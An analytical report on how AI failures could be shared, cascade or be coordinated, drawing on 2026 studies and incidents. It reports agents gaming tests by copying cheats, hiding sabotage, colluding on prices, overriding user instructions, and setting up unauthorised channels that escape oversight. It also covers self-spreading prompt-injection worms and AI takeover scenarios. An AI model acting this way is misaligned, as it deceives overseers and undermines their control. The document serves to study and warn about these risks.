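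In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When Vaid put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive it.

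Agents cheated far more often when they could see a teammate cheat. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
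| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat with no mark | 64% |
| A cheat with no mark and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

An automatic check that accepts bad work can help it spread. Rejecting the work helps, but even when the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: acceptance works as permission, and the record shows agents a method that passes the test.

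The other models differed widely. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% when it contained none. The share rose less for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results are a poor basis for ranking developers.

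Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. In each, one agent was set to cheat in every round, 64 were set to be honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without any mark. On one programming problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from the honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

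Copying cannot explain all of the cheating in the networks. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the free agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but only six agents could see the planted cheater. Vaid found a possible reason in another experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when the record was empty. Some agents in the networks were therefore probably reacting separately to a common cause, the impossible test. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying, because in those Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

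### From one team to separate deployments

Teams of coding agents in real companies also share code and records, so Vaid's results are a serious warning for them. The results are much weaker evidence about largely unrelated deployments. All the agents in a team in Vaid's study worked on the same problem, and copying a cheat was a sure way to pass. A bank's agent and a hospital's agent usually have different tasks and no shared record. Cheating also carried over poorly when both the agent and the task changed. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that had never seen a cheat.

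Deployments that look separate may still be connected unintentionally. Wu and colleagues found that one popular public tool for testing AI agents put supposedly separate test environments on the same default network. They could start a small service in one environment and read its data from another. A second tool gave each environment its own network and blocked the same attempt.

They also tested what an agent does when it takes over another's harmful work. A modified model began a prohibited task in each of 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or recovering a cloud service, and stopped just before the harmful step. The researchers then told a different model to continue. Across four AI services, the second model carried out the harmful step in 40–95% of scenarios, compared with 0–5% when it had an ordinary task. It was also more likely to cause the harm when continuing the work than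 when asked for it directly. This suggests that q can be high even for models that rarely cause harm on their own. But the researchers chose the first model for its weak safeguards, and each piece of work passed only once, so the study did not produce a cascade.

Harmful methods have spread among agents outside a planned experiment. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on a real company.

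### Instructions that copy themselves

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. If the instruction also makes the agent copy it into its own messages or files, it can spread like a computer worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two earlier projects, Morris II and Prompt Infection, with showing this is possible.

Such an instruction could spread very quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single doctored image eventually compromised all of them. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, compromising a million would take about 20 steps, and compromising two million would take only one more.

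Later tests used more realistic software. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that a single message started a self-spreading attack on a widely used type of agent software, on a test system isolated from real users. The attack changed each agent's settings to survive a restart, then spread to every new agent it encountered. The researchers also surveyed public configurations of the software and found that the controls that would have stopped the spread were not switched on in any of them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had also found self-copying instructions. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that simulated agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

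Ideas can spread in a similar way if agents persuade each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. They say an idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that one meeting passes the idea on. If that chance is 20%, each agent would need to meet more than five others.

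In a simulated team of six coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash and some other models took up the idea that AI should dominate humans, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models resisted it. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better. Ideas also changed as agents retold them, and an argument for American dominance eventually became a note about the type of computer the agents were running on. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

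Developers can also lower q, the chance that an instruction takes hold. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training and reports six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest direct test of prompt injection. If q fell by as much in ordinary use, an instruction would have to reach six times as many agents to keep spreading. But attackers will keep looking for new wording, and many deployments run older models.

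All of these instructions and ideas spread in simulations or on test systems. The experiments prove that self-copying text can work, but not how far it would spread among ordinary users' agents, which differ in their models, tools and permissions. The message board of July 2026 is closer to a real outbreak, although those agents shared methods and did not need a self-copying instruction. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a different danger, a research prototype that uses AI to break into one computer after another. Such a worm could infect machines with no AI on them.

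### The Flash Crash of May 2010

Fast automated systems in financial markets have made each other's behaviour worse. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the crash to illustrate a feedback loop, in which a system's output comes back to it as input.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the loop in a joint report. A fund manager started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose price follows a share index. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts, then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

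A five-second pause stopped the fall in futures. The Chicago exchange's software halted trading when it detected that the next trades would move the price too far. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

Pauses made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sudden price change, and when they all stopped, hardly any buyers remained. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., about 15 minutes after the pause in futures, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

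Later research found that high-speed trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The programs belonged to different firms and, unlike the AI traders in the simulated markets described earlier, did not need a shared false input, so a greater variety of programs might not have prevented the loop. The exchange could interrupt the loop because every futures trade passed through one place. AI agents that send each other emails and files across many companies have no such central point, so a similar pause would be much harder to arrange.

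### Could a cascade reach the armed forces?

A cascade could cross from civilian to military systems through shared information, shared infrastructure or human reactions. The examples below involve false news and ordinary software, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

Information can pass between AI systems that have no electronic link. A classified network may have no connection to the public internet, but analysts still bring news reports, photographs and ship positions into it. If civilian AI systems had copied one false report into hundreds of articles, an analyst or an AI system summarising those articles might mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

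False news has already provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016, a website published an invented story that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story had reached him without passing through any military system. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was false, and this ended the matter because neither side was preparing for war, but in a crisis the correction might have come too late.

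Civilian and military users also share equipment. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The same attack cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. These military and civilian failures had a common cause, but failure could also cascade from civilian to military systems if a civilian AI system damaged a power or communications network that a military base relied on.

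Human reactions are the hardest channel to predict. People can stop a cascade by checking a strange report, or extend it by reacting out of fear. If banks and power stations failed in the same hour, a government might suspect an attack and put its forces on alert, even if every military computer was working properly.

Even if each civilian failure is very unlikely to affect the armed forces, a large cascade may well do so because it includes many failures. Suppose that 10,000 civilian systems fail and that each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of misleading a military system. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. How far the failure then spreads depends on R, the average number of other military systems that each failed one causes to fail. R could be well below one if military systems exchange little information and officers check incoming information.

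## Could AI systems fail together on purpose?

Coordinated failure requires AI systems to act together towards an aim of their own, whereas common-cause failures and cascades do not. An "aim" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings. No AI systems are known to have acted together in this way on a scale that endangered a society. The reasons to take the possibility seriously are an argument from 2019, some simple mathematics, and a few experiments and incidents from 2026.

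### Christiano's scenario

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these may amount to seeking influence, by which he means power of any kind, including control of armed forces. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility, so its scores would not distinguish it from a system that simply did what its developers intended.

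Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worries because influence helps with many different goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to perform well in order to gain influence.

The rest of the argument concerns timing:

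1. As long as people can replace systems that misbehave, influence-seeking systems gain most by being useful and looking harmless.
2. A few misbehave anyway. An automated company might run off with its money, or an automated police system might seize resources and resist being shut down. People deal with these cases one by one.
3. Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
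4. Influence-seeking systems can now gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour. Their incentives all change at about the same time, so they stop behaving as intended.

Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which would push more systems into conditions unlike their training. Frightened people would add to the damage. Much of this is an ordinary cascade, but afterwards people would face capable systems that still sought influence, and probably could not get rid of them. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated institutions ignore it.

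The fourth step is uncertain because no sharp line separates a society that can recover from one that cannot. Systems with different information would reach different conclusions about when a society had passed that point. A war would reduce this problem because every system that follows the news would learn of it.

Christiano's scenario assumes that developers fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that developers would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

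Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected there that one vivid story could make readers forget other dangers. In one of Dai's alternatives, AI systems might avoid the difficulties people face in working together by merging their goals or becoming copies of each other. A country that let its AI-run companies merge would gain an advantage over its rivals, and the mergers would continue until a single AI ran the economy and turned on people. Christiano agreed that this would make his own scenario worse.

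Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, thought Christiano's essay misled readers into imagining a takeover without force, and he cited a news article that described it that way. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the scenario, but he expected failure to come before such armies could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. If he is right, banning armed robots would not remove the danger.

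### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower them by outnumbering them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first AI able to do any job a person can do at a computer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines.

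These figures depend on a forecast that such an AI would appear around 2036, and on estimates of what it would cost to train and run. More importantly, Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate against people, and leaves the reasons to later essays. His calculation suggests a joint attack could succeed, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

Karnofsky compares AI systems to people just before a civil war, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together. Each potential rebel has to judge whether enough others will join. This may be easier for copies of a single model than for people.

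### Why copies might act alike without communicating

Copies of a model share the same training, so they can behave differently only because of their instructions, their inputs and chance in how they produce text. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how alike they can be. When 30 agents running on the same model began a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents asked to write short stories on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to create something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed who would do what.

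Human conspirators usually have to communicate, which gives investigators something to intercept. Copies of a model might be able to act together without communicating. If every copy would turn against its operator on learning that a war had begun, news of the war would prompt them all to act.

Anthropic's experiments also suggest limits. Twelve of the 30 agents chose a different name, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. Agents that act alike also don't necessarily help each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal benefits each player but hurts everyone if all do it, the agents could talk to each other but still all settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same time and scored poorly.

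### A threshold model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates when a single AI would gain by confronting people. The result depends on how much weight the AI gives to the future, how likely people are to shut it down and how much it would lose in a confrontation. When there are many AI systems, the result also depends on what the others do.

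Suppose that 1,000 AI systems run a society's essential services, and that an action against people succeeds only if at least 600 of them take part. A misaligned system, meaning one whose aims conflict with its operator's, values success at W and carrying on with its work at S. If it acts and too few others join, people shut it down and it gets nothing. It gains by acting if:

P > S/W

P is the chance that enough others act. If W is 10 and S is 6, P must be above 60%.

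Suppose also that each base model has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that misaligned systems act whenever the formula favours acting. These numbers are only illustrations.

If all 1,000 systems are copies of one misaligned model, each can count on the others to act, so P is 100% and they all act. The chance of a successful joint action is therefore 30%, which is the chance that the model is misaligned.

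Suppose that ten unrelated models run 100 systems each. A misaligned model can succeed only if at least five of the other nine are also misaligned, and the chance of that is only 10%, so it keeps working as normal. There is about a 5% chance that six or more models are misaligned, which would be enough to succeed, but even then none acts because none can detect the others.

Models from different developers may also share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a training method used by all ten developers makes every model misaligned, and that otherwise each model has a separate 12.5% chance of being misaligned. Each model's total chance is still 30%, but two-thirds of it comes from the shared cause. This fraction is the common-cause share, β. For a misaligned model, P is almost equal to β, at about 67%, which is high enough for the model to act. In this example, having ten developers therefore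 prevents a joint action only if β is below S/W.

A war or disaster might weaken society so much that 300 systems would be enough. The table gives the chance of a successful joint action in each case.

| Base models behind the 1,000 systems | If 600 systems are needed | If 300 systems are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Ten, unrelated | 0% | 62% |
| Ten, with a possible shared flaw | 20% | 30% |

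Ten unrelated models are the safest arrangement in normal times but the most dangerous in the crisis, when a misaligned model needs only two of the other nine to join it. It has an 80% chance of finding them, so it acts. Variety protects people when a joint action needs most of the systems, but it increases the risk when a minority is enough, as it did when a single leak could reveal a secret.

The example probably makes joint action look too easy. If each misaligned system expects the others to wait, waiting is best for each, and they may never act. Even modest doubt that the others will act can have this effect. With the possible shared flaw, a one in five chance that the others hold back reduces P from 67% to 53%, which is too low for acting to be the better choice.

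Copies of the same AI system have less reason to doubt that the others will act with them, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice does not cause the others to make the same one. A copy that considered only the effects of its own choice would need some other reason to expect the others to join it.

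*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result using an evolutionary model in which alignment puts AI systems at a disadvantage in normal times but benefits them during shocks. If the instances of an AI model choose separately, some can be aligned while others pursue their own ends. If they must all act alike, either all are aligned or none are, and alignment is harder to sustain.

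### Coordination between agents in 2026

Anthropic also tested whether agents would fix prices. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions, reports that every model tested formed cartels when the traders could send messages.

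Price-fixing shows that agents can work together against other people's interests. It is weaker evidence that they would act against their operators, because the agents in Anthropic's experiment were pursuing profit, as instructed.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI meant the runs to be separate, but one agent left public offers of collaboration and explained how to reuse what it had left behind. Later agents found and used this material.

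AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete a hard task, which a faulty set-up sometimes made harder. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident is good evidence that separate runs can cooperate through what they leave in public places, but not that they shared any aim beyond the test.

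The OpenAI agents that set up an unauthorised message board the same month are a clearer case. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They coordinated, but only to cheat on a test, not to take power. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports OpenAI's belief that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to each other, which may have contributed to the failure.

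Treating all of that summer's incidents as evidence of one tendency would be a mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes.

### Would AI systems keep each other in check?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Christiano's essay, raised the point that AI systems from rival developers might have opposed aims and stop each other from seizing power. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to police each other. Ngo compared them to world leaders, who could perhaps do irreparable harm if they all launched coups at once but are unlikely to, because they have no strong way to coordinate and hold each other to such a plan.

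Dai replied that this has happened without one. During China's Warlord Era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power for themselves. Dai thinks today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup would gain them little. AI systems might gain more, for example if they expected people to take back control later, or if they could seize human property in the confusion.

Ngo answered that the outcome depended on whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate while other systems opposed them. Coordinating would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

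In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives another reason to doubt the balance of power. He argues that people vary enormously, whereas AI developers use broadly similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way. This is the shared flaw that the threshold model describes, and its importance depends on β, which nobody has measured for misalignment. Amodei adds that where attacking is easier than defending, a small share of misaligned systems could do great damage even if the others tried to protect people.

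Even copies of the same model are competitors if each seeks influence for itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that two agents who want the same prize have matching goals but opposed interests.

Instructions can also set copies of a model against each other. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

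In many truces, the agents did what an operator would want. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers followed the result instead of their users' instructions. Agents with conflicting instructions can therefore make a deal against their users' interests. A balance of power between AI systems would not protect people if the systems preferred such a deal to fighting.

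Copies of a model can also behave very differently when their instructions differ. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes simulated towns, including one where every agent ran on a Grok model but a single agent, because of its instructions, committed at least 86% of the crimes. However, the OpenAI agents worked together despite having many different tasks, because they shared the aim of getting a pass. If training gives copies an aim that persists under different instructions, giving them different jobs will not necessarily stop them from working together.

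### Would early failures give warning?

Some misaligned systems would probably act too soon and fail. In the threshold model with a possible shared flaw, a misaligned system cannot detect whether the others are misaligned too, so it acts even when few of them are. If an attempt needs 600 systems to succeed, the chance of a failed attempt is 59%, about three times the chance of a successful one. But if all the systems are copies of one AI model, no attempt in the example fails, because either all the copies act or none do.

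*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason to expect small failures. In its mathematical model, a population of agents that need to cooperate to gain resources can have a threshold size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. A rogue group below the threshold would tend to die out, though the model does not establish where the threshold lies for real agents.

Christiano is less hopeful, because if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a large one. Karnofsky thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but points out that people can go from peace to civil war quickly once they see a chance of success.

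Some people responded well to the warning from the 2026 incidents. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert and tightened its controls. But according to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents created a new message board after the company deleted the old one, so the deletion had not removed whatever led them to coordinate.

### The evidence for lasting hidden aims

Christiano's and Karnofsky's scenarios require systems that keep an unwanted aim for a long time, conceal it and act on it when they get a chance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) called the evidence for extreme forms of power-seeking by misaligned AI "concerning but inconclusive". At the time, there were no public examples of misaligned AI seeking power, and most of the researchers interviewed for the review, all of whom worked on the risk, considered the evidence at least somewhat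 speculative.

The evidence that AI systems deceive people is now much better. In a staged test by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a piece of AI research and admitted it only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed what they had done. But a single act of deception does not show that a system has an aim that lasts from one task to the next.

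Amodei doubts that today's models single-mindedly pursue a coherent goal. He thinks training on human writing gives them something more like a human character. He still expects some of their unwanted behaviours to be persistent and destructive, and to become more dangerous as models become more capable.

The lack of evidence for lasting hidden aims is only partly reassuring, because a system that hid its aim well would pass the same tests as a system without one. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it stopped treating a test as a test, the model behaved worse.

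AI systems may not need a lasting aim to take a dangerous joint action. Anderson argues that something in a shared environment, such as a collection of code that thousands of agents use, could make many of them misaligned at once. The change could also spread from agent to agent, like the copied cheating in Vaid's experiments. Correctly finding that a model had no consistent hidden aim would not rule this out. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot. The agents would not be waiting for society's weakest moment, so they would act then only by chance or because the crisis itself had triggered them.

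## What could a shared failure do in military and nuclear systems?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a single US military analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship and stopped only when officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It is the clearest public example of an AI error that could have led to fighting between nuclear powers.

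### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account. The events happened in this order:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions) and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme.
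3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and halted the operation.

The report's familiar format apparently made a chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence work, so people were late to examine it closely. CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

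CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not name the ship or the chatbot. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many other analysts relied on the same model, or whether a different model would have made the same mistake. The Pentagon and the command did not comment.

One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war", but a boarding might also have ended in an apology. In a 1993 case that involved no AI, US officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute ended weeks later, when inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none of the ingredients on board. The 2026 error was more dangerous because US forces were already fighting in the region and planned to board the ship by force.

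### Why one chatbot might be enough

The ship case counts against the idea that the main danger comes from many systems failing together. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, contrasts it with the disasters people in the AI industry fear, such as thousands of agents hacking all vital infrastructure at once. Biddle finds those scenarios vague. In the ship case, a single language model nearly misled the United States into war while people were directly supervising it. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reports that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made a similar argument in The Guardian, and notes that nobody had independently verified CNN's report.

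The objection is reasonable, because errors like this one can become common without a shared model, cascade or coordination. Suppose 1,000 analysts each write one AI-assisted report a day, and one report in 100,000 contains a false alarm this serious. Such an alarm would appear about once every 100 days, even if every error were independent. If one false alarm is enough to start a war, the situation resembles the leaked secret described earlier, where correlation reduced the risk.

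The false alarm did not lead to a boarding in this case because officials went back to the evidence and did not repeat the chatbot's mistake. If they had asked a second chatbot to check the first, and it had misread the manifest in the same way, the boarding might have gone ahead. An AI error is therefore most dangerous when the next check repeats it. Biddle's criticism applies better to stories of coordinated attack than to this more ordinary kind of shared failure.

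### When two sources make the same mistake

People reasonably trust a report more when a second source agrees with it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the two sources tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that one in 100 suspicious ships carries weapons parts. An AI system flags 90% of the ships that do, and wrongly flags 5% of the ships that don't. A flagged ship has only about a 15% chance of carrying weapons parts, because innocent ships are so much more common. The table shows the chance when a second, equally accurate system flags the same ship.

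| Correlation between the two systems' errors | Chance that the ship carries weapons parts |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 77% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 (identical) | 15% |

A commander who assumed the systems were independent would believe the 77% figure in every case. If the systems were identical, the commander would be about five times too confident, because the second system would have raised their confidence without adding any information.

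Two analysts in one office may well use the same chatbot on the same documents, and a careful superior could allow for that when the two agree. Agreement between two agencies is more persuasive because they have separate staff and secrets. The agencies may also use models from different companies, which should make shared errors less likely, but such models often choose the same wrong answer on exam questions. Nobody has published a similar measurement for intelligence reports.

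Intelligence services already know a related problem called circular reporting, in which one source reaches them by several routes and looks like several sources. They can guard against it by tracing each report to its origin. Tracing would not reveal a misreading shared by two agencies' AI systems, because the systems might have misread different evidence in the same way.

Rival states keep their intelligence secret from each other, but they can see each other's forces. Suppose two rivals rely on models that mistake a certain kind of military exercise for preparation for an attack. When the second state holds such an exercise, the first state's analysts misread it and the state puts its forces on alert. The second state's analysts see the alert, reach a similar conclusion, and their state puts its own forces on alert, which the first state takes as proof that it was right. The shared error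 is a common cause, and the exchange of alerts is a cascade. After the first round, even a perfectly accurate model would report greater danger, because the alerts are real.

No such exchange of AI-driven alerts is publicly known. It is also unclear how much rival armed forces' models have in common. Distillation can give models from different countries some of the same weaknesses, and an Iran-linked user worked with the same family of models as US forces, but neither fact shows that two governments' warning staff would misread the same exercise.

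### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A false alarm does less harm if leaders and their advisers respond cautiously, and researchers have tested whether language models would. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. They chose their actions from a scale of escalation whose highest level was all-out nuclear war.

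At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, mostly smaller battlefield weapons. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

No people played in Payne's games, so the 95% can't be compared with a human figure. The New York Post nevertheless claimed in a headline that AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war, and Singer calls the headline accurate. In an earlier study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared experts with language models in a different crisis game and found that the two broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions.

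Payne's rules also affected the results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the simulation included random accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, an accident could move that action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Accidents became possible only nine steps below all-out war. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

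The critique suggests that GPT-5.2 was simply unlucky and Claude lucky. Luck clearly mattered, and 21 games with three models are too few for a reliable ranking. But luck doesn't fully explain GPT-5.2's results, because its choices were already extreme before the accidents. It is also reasonable to simulate accidents, since soldiers in a real crisis may misunderstand orders or act without them.

Nearly every game involved nuclear weapons, whichever developers' models were playing, but the models differed in how far they escalated and why. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A government that tested it only in games without a deadline might therefore have thought it safer than it was.

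The 95% figure does not measure how closely two models' decisions were linked. At least one player would use nuclear weapons in 95% of games if each did so independently in 78% of its games, or if the two always acted alike and each did so in 95%. Researchers would have to put models from many developers in exactly the same position many times and compare their choices to distinguish these possibilities.

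For a leader seeking advice, however, a shared tendency may matter more than correlation. If two advisers recommend escalation in nearly every crisis, the second is no check on the first, even if the correlation between them (ρ) is zero.

Older models showed the same tendency. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, describes giving five of them the role of strategic decision-makers. Nearly all tended to escalate. A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

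A model that plays a fictional president may behave differently from one that summarises intelligence for a real president. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The games are only indirectly relevant to that advisory role, because a human strategist can ignore the advice.

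### Soldiers who can refuse

Shared failure could also affect how armed forces carry out orders. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) argues that automation would remove a protection that armies have so far had against this. Torges describes an army as a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller ones for the level below. For example, "Take and hold this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and attack a particular target. An army can act together only because its members usually obey.

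A soldier can question an order that doesn't fit the situation, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful", so if a commander is mad, mistaken or taking orders from an enemy, the damage does not automatically spread to everyone below. Torges calls this limited independence a safety valve.

Suppose an army replaces people who could refuse an order with machines that always obey. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take directions from its pilot. Human pilots in their place could hesitate or refuse. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad goal, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and directs the other drones itself. If armies kept automating up the chain of command, one person might eventually control a fully automated force, and a corrupted order from the top would reach every weapon without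 resistance.

Torges calls this the extreme case, but the risk rises well before it. It depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force, because a handful is much easier to compromise than a thousand. Torges identifies three threats:

- Outsiders, such as an enemy state, could hack one of the systems that control large parts of the force and turn those parts against the rest.
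- Insiders could use the force to stage a coup, which would need far fewer willing participants than coups need today.
- The AI systems themselves could make a catastrophic mistake, or be misaligned and use their position to remove the government from power.

This concentration can happen even if nobody wants it. Autonomous systems do not tire or panic, and they may cost less than soldiers. Once one state automates its forces, its rivals may feel they have to follow.

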